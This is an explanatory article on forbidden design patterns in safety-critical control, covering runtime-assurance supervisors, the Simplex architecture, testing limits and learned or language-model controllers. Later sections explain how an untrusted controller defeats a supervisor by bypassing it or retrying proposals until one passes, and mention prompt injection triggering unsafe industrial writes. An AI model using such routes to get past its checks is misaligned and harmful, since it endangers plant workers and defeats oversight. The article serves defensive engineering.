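# Forbidden design patterns in safety-critical control systems and why they count as design failure

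## Control loops, supervisors and the idea of a forbidden pattern

A control system, such as a thermostat, an autopilot or the computer that runs a chemical plant, measures a physical process and acts on it to keep it near a desired condition. The system is safety-critical if its failure could kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Engineers reject some designs for safety-critical systems, called forbidden design patterns, because the way the parts connect allows accidents that better parts would not prevent. Examples include a neural network that sends commands directly to a machine and a safety device that the controller can overrule.

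### The control loop and an example vessel

Most control systems have the same basic structure, called a control loop. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a loop made up of sensors that take measurements, a controller that turns the measurements into commands according to set points (the wanted values), and actuators, such as valves, breakers and motors, that receive the commands. The system being controlled is called the plant, whether it is a factory, an aircraft or a car. When the plant changes, the sensors measure the change and the cycle repeats, often many times a second.

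A hypothetical but ordinary heated reactor vessel holds a chemical mixture that must never go above 200 °C. The sensor is a thermometer, and the actuators are an electric heater and a cooling valve. The controller is a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is a neural network trained on records of past batches, and it sets the heater power once a second. The operator wants it because it brings each batch to a working temperature of 180 °C faster than the old controller did. Nobody can predict what power it will set for every possible combination of readings.

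A separate safety function, an action meant to bring the plant to a safe state or hold it there, must therefore keep the mixture below 200 °C. *Overview of IEC 61508 & Functional Safety* (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2022), an introduction to the general standard for electronic safety systems, gives the similar example of a valve that should open in 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, to prevent a pressure vessel from rupturing. A second requirement, the safety integrity level (SIL), sets how dependably the valve must do this, on a scale from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The valve has SIL 2 and a risk reduction of 150, so a rupture that would otherwise occur about once in 10 years should occur about once in 1,500 years. SIL 1 covers risk reductions between 10 and 100, and each further level raises the range tenfold.

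The neural network carries no such grade. The design problem is to let it run the heater anyway.

### Supervisor, fallback and two boundaries

The usual safeguard is a supervisor, a component that checks the controller's commands or the plant's state and can block, change or replace a command. The vessel's supervisor is a small conventional program that can cut the heater and open the cooling valve. Those two actions are the fallback, the simpler control action that takes over when the supervisor intervenes. Guarding an untrusted controller with a trusted supervisor during operation is called runtime assurance.

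*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), describes the supervisor as a mathematical function. Its inputs are the state of the plant, *x*, and the command that the controller wants, *u*<sub>des</sub>. Its output is the command that the actuator receives, *u*<sub>act</sub>. The function has to keep the plant safe and, subject to that, should keep *u*<sub>act</sub> as close as possible to *u*<sub>des</sub>. It does not depend on how the controller works inside, so the controller can be a neural network, a human pilot or a later version of the software, and engineers need not verify the supervisor again when the controller changes.

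"Safe" can refer to two different boundaries here. The safe envelope is the set of plant states in which operation is permitted. Designers write it as the set of all *x* for which φ(*x*) ≥ 0, where φ measures distance from the limit. If *T* is the temperature of the mixture, the vessel's envelope is 200 − *T* ≥ 0.

A state can lie inside this envelope and already be lost. Hobbs and colleagues give the case of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, so it breaks no rule, but no braking will save it. The states from which the fallback can still keep the plant inside the envelope form a smaller set, the recoverable set. Its defining property is that a plant which starts inside it, with the fallback in control, stays inside it for all later time:

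*x*(*t*₀) ∈ *C* ⟹ *x*(*t*) ∈ *C* for all *t* ≥ *t*₀

where *C* is the recoverable set. (Hobbs and colleagues use the names "constraint set" for the envelope and "safe set" for the recoverable states. Other writers use others.)

In the vessel, the difference comes from stored heat. The heating element is hotter than the mixture, so the temperature keeps rising for a while after the power goes off. If *R* is this further rise with the heater off and the valve open, the recoverable set is the set of states where *T* + *R* ≤ 200. Suppose *R* is 8 °C after a spell at full power and 1 °C after a spell near idle. When the thermometer in the mixture reads 195 °C, the vessel is recoverable in the second case but not in the first. A supervisor that only compares the thermometer reading with 200 °C therefore checks the wrong boundary. The recoverable set also depends on the fallback, so it grows if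 the vessel has a larger cooling valve and shrinks if the valve sticks.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard way to assemble these parts is the Simplex architecture, in which a supervisor switches between an untrusted high-performance controller and a trusted fallback. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted factories to be able to change their control software while it ran. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, they describe a research department that had found a way to improve a plant's yield with a minor change to the processing sequence. The line manager refused the change because the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had brought the whole process down.

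Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote, then the standard practice for reliability, did not help. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old majority outvotes them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues replaced identical copies with analytic redundancy, in which two controllers may give different outputs, and one may be much better than the other, provided both meet the same basic requirements. Similarly, an oxygen mask is a poorer way to breathe on an airliner than a pressurised cabin, but both keep the passengers alive.

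Applied to the vessel, with one cycle per second, the design works like this:

1. The sensor readings go to the neural network, to the fallback and to the supervisor.
2. The network computes a heater power, say 100 per cent. The fallback's own command is ready too: heater off, valve open.
3. The supervisor computes the state that the vessel would reach by the end of the cycle if the heater received the network's command. Suppose the mixture is at 191.8 °C and another second at full power would add 0.5 °C. The result is 192.3 °C, with a further rise of 8 °C still to come.
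4. The supervisor tests whether that state is recoverable. The sum is 200.3, which is over 200, so the supervisor blocks the command and sends the fallback's command to the actuators. Had the sum been 200 or less, the network's command would have passed unchanged.
5. The fallback stays in control until the vessel is well inside the recoverable set, and the supervisor then hands the heater back to the network.

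The gap between the switching point in step 4 and the return in step 5 is meant to help keep the system stable. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) warns that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable if the designer has not planned the hand-overs, and lists hysteresis (different thresholds for leaving and returning) among the remedies.

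The supervisor never establishes that the network's command is good. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses a sorting program to explain why it doesn't have to. If a slow sorting routine is proven correct and a fast one is not, a system can run the fast one under a time limit and quickly check that its output is in order. If the output is late or wrong, the system uses the slow routine, so the result is always correct. In control, there is often no way to tell whether a command is right, but it is safe to carry out a command of unknown quality as long as the simple controller can still handle the resulting state. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept the rest.

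According to Sha, the Boeing 777 follows the same principle. Its normal flight controller is elaborate and new to that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had by then been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the region where the secondary controller can keep it stable.

All this depends on conditions, including three that Sha says engineers must verify. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part or the switching software. The simple part must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers assume can happen. The 1995 report adds that where a safety unit is in use, the application software may communicate with the outside, perhaps including the devices themselves, only through that unit. Otherwise the unit could not hold the application in a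 safe state.

Sha and colleagues demonstrated this approach with a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over without constant correction. They invited members of the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and to add any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but could not make it worse. Nesti and colleagues repeated the exercise with neural networks as the untrusted controllers, on another pendulum and on a wheeled rover, and found that the fallback prevented faults from the learned part. They could calculate the recoverable set for the pendulum, which is comparatively easy because a pendulum is a small plant with well-understood equations. For the rover, as is probably the case for most real plants, they could not write equations that covered every dangerous situation, so they set limits on speed and on distance from obstacles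 instead.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from service in which a human took the place of the untrusted controller. During a training flight over Arizona in May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, acting as supervisor, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Even so, Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance adds confidence but does not replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

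Some supervisors trim a command instead of switching controllers as Simplex does. In the vessel, that would mean cutting the heater from 100 to perhaps 60 per cent. In work on self-driving vehicles, the pairing of a controller with a supervisor is commonly called "doer/checker". The patent *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) defines doing as performing the control and checking as confirming that the control signals are safe to execute, and it describes Simplex as two doers and one checker. A plain doer/checker pair has no second doer, so if the signals are unsafe the checker shuts the function down, which a vessel can usually tolerate but an aircraft in flight cannot.

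### Patterns, anti-patterns and lists of prohibitions

A design pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring problem. The architect Christopher Alexander introduced the idea for buildings, and software engineers adopted it. Simplex is a design pattern in this sense. An anti-pattern, a term the programmer Andrew Koenig coined in 1995, is a common solution that looks reasonable but does more harm than good, and for which a better, documented alternative exists. Engineers need warnings about anti-patterns because they look reasonable, and the documented alternative gives engineers something else to build.

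Engineers have published such warnings for control systems, some firmer than others. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety*, tell designers not to let a doer that is not safety-critical override a safety-critical checker. The warning is an excerpt from a conference paper, *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019), which draws on first-hand experience of faults in numerous safety cases, the documents in which a developer argues that a system is safe. So working teams have made this mistake, though the paper's abstract gives no count.

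*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) reviews the arrangements available to an aircraft designer who wants to use machine learning, and some of its judgments come close to bans. Fenn and colleagues think a single-channel design, in which the learned component has nothing beside it, is unlikely to be acceptable when the safety requirements are moderate or higher. They are nearly as doubtful about "value overriding", where a worst-case figure replaces a learned component's estimate only when its reported uncertainty is high. In the vessel, that would let the safety margin shrink whenever the network's reported uncertainty was low, but aviation rules require margins for conditions that nobody foresaw. They see compelling evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation, but spend several pages on how hard it is to specify a supervisor for a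 learned component.

The bluntest list is also the one with the least authority. Samizo-AITL's *AITL Control Architecture*, a short 2026 specification on a personal engineering site, divides control among three main layers. A PID controller, the classic formula that corrects a plant according to its present, accumulated and changing error, does the real-time work. A finite state machine, which is a fixed set of modes with rules for moving between them, permits or stops it. A large language model analyses logs and proposes improvements outside the loop. Under the heading "Forbidden Design Patterns" the specification names four things that it counts as design failure:

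- putting the language model in the control loop
- letting the state machine optimise or learn
- adaptive control that is always on
- stop thresholds without defined numbers

The specification deliberately omits background and argument, and Samizo-AITL's *AITL-H*, on the same site, describes a related project as being at the conceptual and testing stage. The list is an example of how forbidden patterns are written down, and it does not prove anything about the four items. Its first ban is also stricter than Simplex, which would allow almost any controller in the loop if a sound supervisor stood between it and the plant.

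Six arrangements fall short of that proviso, each in its own way:

- A learned component commands the plant directly: the network's output goes to the heater with no supervisor in between.
- The controller, or a special operating mode, can bypass or overrule the supervisor.
- The supervisor fails together with what it supervises, for instance because both depend on one thermometer.
- The safety limits, or the controller behind them, go on changing by learning while the vessel runs.
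- The intervention comes after the vessel has left the recoverable set, or the fallback is itself dangerous.
- A human operator watching a screen is the only safeguard.

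## Why these faults cannot be removed by tuning

Tuning changes a controller's gains, thresholds, weights or training data but leaves the structure of the system as it was. It takes little effort and often works, but it does not fix the six arrangements above. The reasons begin with how engineers classify failures.

### Random and systematic failure

IEC 61508, the IEC's general standard, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a part has degraded. A systematic failure has a fixed cause and "can only be eliminated by a modification of the design" or of something comparable, such as the manufacturing process or the operating procedures. This is the standard's 2010 wording, as given in *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary. A more general entry, *systematic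 failure* (2015), adds that deliberately applying the same conditions can make the failure happen again.

If the relay that switches the vessel's heater wears out and sticks, the failure is random. A new relay fixes it, and a second relay in series protects against it. But suppose the neural network sets full power whenever the batch is small and the room is cold, because its training records included no batch like that. An identical replacement network will do the same, and so will a spare copy running alongside it.

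The line between systematic and random failures is not always clear. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list for safety specialists, Morgan (2018) finds the definitions mystifying and raises the case of stray photons that change a bit in memory. Software is easier to classify. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) point out that software does not wear out. Its faults are there from the start, and chance enters only through the inputs it happens to receive. A systematic failure can therefore look random from outside, and engineers can sensibly give it a rate.

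The definition of systematic failure rules out repair, replacement and duplication as fixes, but it does not by itself rule out tuning. A wrong number in the supervisor is also a systematic failure, and correcting it modifies the design. It takes more argument to show that some systematic failures remain whatever numbers are chosen.

### What testing can establish

Engineers stop tuning when the test results are good enough, so the tests limit what tuning can prove. A standard piece of statistics, the rule of three, gives the limit. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials that a system with rate *p* would get through them all only 5 per cent of the time:

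(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The last step holds because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*.

The rule is easy to satisfy for modest targets. The pressure valve in the IEC's example has a risk reduction of 150, so it may fail about once in 150 demands, and 450 demands without a failure would support the claim. The usual requirement for critical aircraft systems is far stricter, at fewer than 10<sup>−9</sup> catastrophic failures per hour. By the rule of three, supporting that claim takes 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running side by side would need 34 years, and a single failure in that time would invalidate the result.

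The requirement is less extravagant than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at a rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, but another part of the standard says that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

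Repeatedly testing and repairing a program does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment in which programmers ran six programs, removed each bug as it appeared and ran them again. In one program, the probability of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. But a program that handles ten inputs a second and may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions needs a failure probability of about 3 × 10<sup>−15</sup> per input. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach this level, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even with one input a minute and tests run a thousand times faster than real time, they estimated that finding it would take between 19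 and 66 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the test records of a command and control system. The testers needed 22 times as long as the average time between failures to raise that average to 289 units of running time, and 70 times as long to raise it to 1,054 units. Testing removes the faults that cause failures most often first, so those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

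These figures come from conventional programs. Retraining a network changes its response to many inputs at once, so it might improve faster. But it might also make things worse somewhere else, and that matters more in a safety case. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even an ordinary repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on the harm it does, and that only a long period of failure-free running can give confidence that it has not. How much confidence? For an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, they derive the probability of surviving a further time *t* after a failure-free period *t*₀ as

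*R*(*t*) = *t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. A team that retrains its network every month never has more than a month of evidence for the version in use.

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) also warn that a system that engineers have corrected until it passes a fixed set of simulations is free of the bugs those simulations can find, but may still fail in a slightly different situation. This problem with reusing the same tests is known as the pesticide paradox.

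Computing has become much cheaper since 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at their argument and agree that simulation now makes very long tests feasible. The doubt is now about whether the simulator is accurate and whether each answer is judged correctly. They also reject the common reading that their work set a fixed numerical limit for all software. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it, which is a reason to build systems that make good evidence easy to collect.

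### The measured accident rate

One objection is that these faults don't matter if accidents are rare. People care about injuries, and a badly structured system that hurts nobody is better than a well-structured one that hurts someone.

This argument has some merit. The textbook chapter *Safety*, which deals with machine learning in ordinary software products, accepts a delivery robot as safe enough if its developers can show that it has far fewer accidents than human operators. Littlewood and Strigini note that human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable surgical robot would lower the risk in many cases. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* questions whether critical software needs such extreme reliability figures, but accepts that testing before service cannot demonstrate the level that avionics requires.

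A measured accident rate can show whether a system is safe enough when there are very many exposures and each accident is limited in scale, as with a large fleet of driverless cars. This does not work for a reactor vessel, where the aim is to prevent the first accident, because the operator would have to run the risk to measure it. A measured rate also applies only to one version of a system in one environment. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met their target of no more than three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

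Calculated rates are a poor substitute. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, reports that expensive analyses supporting claims that accidents are very improbable are often wrong, and does not attribute this to dishonesty. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, disputes the idea of a single rate, arguing that a safe system satisfies several constraints at once and that a low total risk does not excuse a breach of one of them.

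Littlewood and Strigini see two honest choices when nobody can show that a system meets its target. The operator can leave the system out of service, or society can openly accept a weaker target, at least for the early years. The second choice is a political decision about acceptable risk, and engineers should not present it as a technical finding.

### A controller that tries to cause harm

The other way to assess the vessel is to ask what happens when the network goes wrong, rather than how often it does. *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* contains a thought experiment in which the doer is malicious, knows every detail of the design and tries to do the worst it can. The doer includes any sensors, actuators and software that the designers regard as unrelated to safety. If it could compromise safety, it is relevant to safety, and engineers must build it to the same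 high standard as the checker. Anyone who argues that such behaviour is unlikely in practice needs strong evidence.

We assume the vessel's network is malicious, though nobody believes it is, because this covers every fault it could have, including faults no one has imagined. With no supervisor, a malicious network sets the heater to 100 per cent and leaves it there. With a sound supervisor, it can ruin batches and trigger the fallback repeatedly, but it cannot push the mixture past 200 °C. If it can also send a message that switches the supervisor off, the result is the same as having no supervisor. Retraining the network does not change any of these outcomes.

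Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a formal version. Their "generator" is any untrusted source of proposed actions, such as a learned controller or a language model. In each cycle, the supervisor draws up a set *Â* of actions it will admit. The set *A*<sub>viable</sub>(*x*) contains the actions that are acceptable when the plant is in state *x*, meaning they keep the plant within its rules and leave the fallback able to recover it. The supervisor has only an estimate of *x*, so the two sets can differ. It makes an error whenever *Â* contains any action outside *A*<sub>viable</sub>(*x*).

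The theorem depends on a no-bypass assumption. The actuator carries out the proposed action if it is in *Â*, and otherwise the fallback takes over. The generator has no other route to the actuator, and its output about its own proposals cannot affect which actions are in *Â*.

The first part of Theorem 1 concerns a single cycle. The highest probability of carrying out an unacceptable proposal, over all possible generators, is exactly the probability that the supervisor makes an error. It cannot be higher, because an unacceptable proposal can reach the actuator only if it is in *Â*. Wan and colleagues allow generators that know the plant's true state and the contents of *Â*, and one of these will pick an unacceptable action whenever *Â* contains one, so the maximum is reached.

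The second part covers a run of *T* cycles:

*P*(violation) ≤ *ᾱ*₁ + *ᾱ*₂ + … + *ᾱ*<sub>*T*</sub> + *η*

Here *ᾱ*<sub>*t*</sub> is an upper limit on the probability that the supervisor makes an error in cycle *t*, and *η* is the risk left over in the design-time argument that the fallback keeps the plant safe. If the supervisor computes *Â* deterministically, the bound can be as simple as Γ + *η*, where Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the supervisor's estimated range.

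The bound contains no term for the generator, so it stays the same whether the operator trains the generator better, replaces it halfway through a batch or loses control of it to an attacker. These changes affect how often the fallback has to step in, so tuning the network affects the vessel's output but not the guarantee. The guarantee no longer holds if the no-bypass assumption is false. If the generator can write directly to the actuator some fraction of the time, that fraction of the unacceptable actions it attempts will get through, and nothing in the structure limits how often it attempts them.

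Wan and colleagues also describe a common kind of supervisor that does not meet the theorem's condition, although each of its decisions looks sound. It tests every proposal separately and has a 5 per cent chance of admitting an unacceptable one. When it rejects a proposal, the generator sends another, as planning programs and language models often do. Suppose all the proposals are unacceptable and the test's errors are independent. The probability that at least one gets through in *k* tries is then

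1 − (1 − 0.05)<sup>*k*</sup>

which is 40 per cent after 10 tries and 92 per cent after 50. Nobody has to intend it. How bad the effect is depends on the test: if its errors always occur together, retrying makes no difference, and if they never coincide, one proposal is certain to get through within 20 tries.

An engineer could tune the test to be stricter. With a false-admission rate of 0.1 per cent, the probability of at least one false admission in 50 tries falls to about 5 per cent. But it reaches 63 per cent after 1,000 tries, which take a generator 17 minutes at one attempt a second. The structural repair is to have the supervisor certify the whole set of admissible actions together, so that the chance of any error in the set is 5 per cent. The generator can then retry any number of times within that cycle without increasing that chance.

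The theorem covers only one supervisor on one path to the actuator, and it gives no method for finding the acceptable actions. It also does not imply that a plant needs a sound supervisor to be safe, because a plant without one may run for years unharmed if its controller never does anything dangerous.

### Where the trust goes

With a supervisor, engineers no longer have to trust the network, but they do have to trust the supervisor, its sensors and the fallback. In the bound above, Γ and *η* measure how much trust is still needed. Adding a supervisor is worthwhile only if those three parts are easier to check than the network.

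Littlewood and Strigini observe in their 2011 article that some nuclear protection systems could in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system, while air traffic control depends on huge networks of interacting software. Engineers can hope to argue that a very small program contains no faults. Littlewood and Strigini call the strength of that argument the probability of perfection, and think that good engineering practice and formal proof are better evidence for it than for any particular failure rate. This kind of argument cannot help a neural network much because, as *Safety* points out, learned models have no meaningful specification, so it may not be clear what a correct one would do.

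But protective equipment can also make matters worse. NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its computer control system, and added a redundancy manager to guard against software errors. Leveson reports in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that every software problem found in the tests was in the redundancy manager, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

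Supervisors are under pressure to grow in the same way. A simple supervisor has to be cautious. To keep its calculations short, it might leave a wide margin around every obstacle, which makes a self-driving car take a longer route or stay out of a narrow alley. When customers complain, the designers are tempted to make the supervisor more permissive. *Command Override Anti-Pattern* treats this as an unavoidable trade-off, since a more permissive supervisor is more complex and engineers then have to build more of the system to the highest standard. The sceptic is right if the supervisor ends up as complex as the controller, or if it checks only some of the dangers, because the designers are then relying on the controller to handle the rest.

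Trusting the supervisor instead of the controller looks like a good choice for the vessel, because the supervisor only adds up a few numbers and compares the total with 200. For a car in city traffic, the supervisor may need much of the same perception as the controller to decide what is safe, so it is much less clear that trusting the supervisor is better.

### Accidents in which no part failed

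The argument so far has assumed a fault inside a component, but Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has spent decades studying accidents in which no component was faulty. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes her general explanation that accidents result from "inadequate control or enforcement of constraints". A constraint here is a rule about the whole system, such as "the mixture stays below 200 °C". If nothing in the design enforces the rule, an accident can happen even when every part does its job.

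Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. As the engineers expected, the spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software treated these signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines, so the lander crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but nobody had accounted for the effect of one on the other. The book reports a similar loss at a British chemical reactor, where a computer controlled both the flow of catalyst and the cooling water. All the components, including the software, worked as specified, so more reliable components would not have prevented the loss.

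Better components can even increase the danger. A gas tank with thicker walls is less likely to burst, but if it does, it may burst at a higher pressure and cause more damage. A tank with thinner walls and a relief valve is safer. *Safety* treats accuracy and robustness (steadiness under small changes in the input) in machine learning as forms of reliability, so improving them makes mistakes less frequent but not less harmful. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same reasoning to training. A training objective can make a harmful output less likely but cannot exclude it, and it combines many dangerous situations into one score without describing any of them. For the vessel, a term that penalises high temperatures would make the network less likely to exceed the limit but would not enforce it.

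Leveson also doubts that investigators can reliably identify the part to improve. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, when the pilot entered "R" in the flight computer for a radio beacon called Rozo. The letter selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. Leveson gives seven explanations for the selection of the wrong beacon, each sufficient by itself. They include the pilot's failure to check the new course, the mismatch between the printed chart and the computer, the airline's training and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. An investigator who stops at any one of them will correct that problem and leave the others in place.

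Almost any accident looks like a missing constraint afterwards, but a designer cannot tell from Leveson's general statement which constraints a particular structure fails to enforce. The designer can identify them by assuming a malicious controller, at least for faults on the path to the actuator.

### Separating a design fault from a tuning fault

Together, the thought experiment and the theorem give a test that a reviewer can use on a real system:

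1. List the untrusted parts, and assume that they do the worst they can.
2. List the settings of the trusted parts, such as the supervisor's thresholds and the fallback's gains.
3. Look for settings that keep the plant inside the safe envelope whatever the untrusted parts do, while still letting the plant do its job.

A system has a tuning fault if such settings exist but it is not using them, and a design fault if none exist, in which case its structure has to change. The test must require the system to do its job, because a supervisor that never lets the heater come on would otherwise pass.

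The vessel's crude supervisor, which cuts the heater only when the thermometer reads 200 °C, has a tuning fault. Suppose that 8 °C is the largest rise that can follow after the heater goes off, and that one more second at full power adds at most 0.5 °C. A threshold of 191.5 °C then keeps the mixture at or below 200 °C however the network behaves, and the vessel can still reach its working temperature of 180 °C. The engineer changes one number. (The failure was still systematic by the IEC's definition, so "systematic" and "structural" do not mean the same thing.)

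The same supervisor would have a design fault with a different heater. If the further rise could be 25 °C, the threshold would have to be 174.5 °C or lower, and the vessel could never reach 180 °C. No threshold would work, so the supervisor would need another measurement, such as the temperature of the heating element, or the vessel would need stronger cooling.

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, had a design fault. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains that the designers had removed many of the hardware interlocks, which physically prevent unsafe actions, and relied on software for the safety checks. If the software failed in the worst way, almost no adjustment could have stopped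 the beam.

Leveson and Turner found that correcting each software flaw in the Therac-25 as it came to light did not solve the machine's safety problems. They also found that an earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same error that was implicated in the deaths at Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. The two machines differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled experiment, but it is unusually direct evidence that a system's structure can determine whether a fault is deadly.

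The US regulator reached a similar conclusion at the time. In a letter that appears in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, it rejected the manufacturer's repair plan as insufficient. It required the manufacturer to correct three software problems and install an interlock on the turntable, the moving part that carried the equipment for the machine's different beams. It wanted hospitals to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment until both were done.

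## A learned component that commands the plant directly

The single-channel design is the simplest of the six arrangements, with no supervisor between the learned component and the actuator. It is cheap and quick, and it would probably produce good batches in the vessel on most days.

### A wrong command on its way to the heater

Suppose the vessel is at 180 °C with a small batch in a cold room, the case that was missing from the network's training data. The thermometer reads correctly. The network should reduce the heat, but it sets the heater to 100 per cent. The heater carries out the command, and a limit on the range of commands would not help, because the network normally uses 100 per cent early in every batch.

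At full power the mixture warms by 0.5 °C a second. After 24 seconds it is at 192 °C, and stored heat will raise it another 8 °C even if the power is cut. A fallback would have to cut the power by then to keep the mixture from passing 200 °C. This design has no fallback, so the mixture passes 200 °C after 40 seconds. The thermometer sends a reading every second, but only the network receives it. Feedback normally corrects a disturbance because the controller responds sensibly to each new reading, but here the network is the faulty part.

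Fenn and colleagues list five kinds of software failure for analysts to consider: an output can have the wrong value, be missing, be unrequested, come too early or come too late. All five reach the plant in a single-channel design. For example, if the network's computer crashes while the vessel is heating up, the heater may hold its last setting.

### Requirements that fall on the learned component

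A learned component that commands the plant alone must meet every safety requirement of the function it performs. Fenn and colleagues divide these into limits on how often the component may fail and requirements for assurance, meaning evidence that its developers worked rigorously enough to keep systematic faults out. Civil aviation grades assurance from level E up to level A, the strictest.

Fenn and colleagues find that a developer currently has no good way to meet either type of requirement with machine learning. There is no broadly accepted way to work out how often a learned component will fail in ways that affect safety, and engineers have not agreed on how to demonstrate assurance. One team claimed in 2020 to have determined such failure rates for an aviation application, but withheld the details of its method from wider scrutiny. Fenn and colleagues would still consider a single channel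 where the safety requirements are minimal, perhaps because the system has a limited use.

Adding a supervisor lets the designer divide the requirements. For conventional software, a simple monitor typically must meet level A and the complex function level C. This division eases the requirements on a learned component less than it appears to. Under current aviation processes, the component must still meet level C, and the monitor must detect all of the component's failure conditions in all operating conditions. Developers must also show that no failure of the component can disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think isolation could meet this last requirement, but they are unsure whether a learned component can meet the others.

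More training does not easily close the gap. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that learned components have significant error rates, partly because sensors capture only part of the environment and partly because learning is statistical. Training usually minimises the average error, which favours common cases over rare ones. If one batch in 1,000 is small and starts in a cold room, a network that mishandles every such batch can still be right 99.9 per cent of the time. A network can also learn an accidental pattern, as when a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. The report adds that controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) can be highly effective but may become unstable and cause crashes.

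The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they give too little weight to rare events. They propose redesigning the components to keep a verified accuracy in every operating condition, with training data chosen scenario by scenario. If this worked, a single channel might become acceptable for more uses. But the same report finds that developers have to assume the training data covers every important way new situations can differ, and cannot check this before the system goes into service.

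### Advisory systems that write to the plant

Some single-channel designs are hard to recognize. A company may call a language model an assistant or adviser but also let it write set points. The ordinary controller between the model and the heater doesn't protect against a bad set point, though it looks like a safeguard, because it tries to reach whatever set point it receives. If the model writes 210 °C, a working PID controller will heat the vessel to 210 °C.

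Developers are already connecting language models to industrial equipment. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) describes a model with tools to read, write and adjust values on a machine through OPC UA, a common industrial communication standard. The model interprets the user's request, selects the tool and supplies the values. *IndustriConnect* (2026) presents adapters that link AI assistants to industrial equipment, with a configuration switch that allows or forbids writing. When writing is on, every request runs with the adapter's full privileges, and nobody has to approve individual operations. The paper lists this as a security gap, warns that hostile text in the model's input could trigger unintended writes, and recommends human approval for safety-critical writes. The switch does not check the value being written or the state of the plant, so it is not a supervisor.

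Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, measured what language models do with write access to a real plant, an air-handling system of the kind that keeps industrial dry rooms dry. The models could change set points only through a safety layer, which applied these checks in order:

- whether the run allowed changes to that set point
- whether the value was within its permitted range
- whether a person had recently written to the plant
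- whether the change respected limits on step size, hourly change, total change and waiting time

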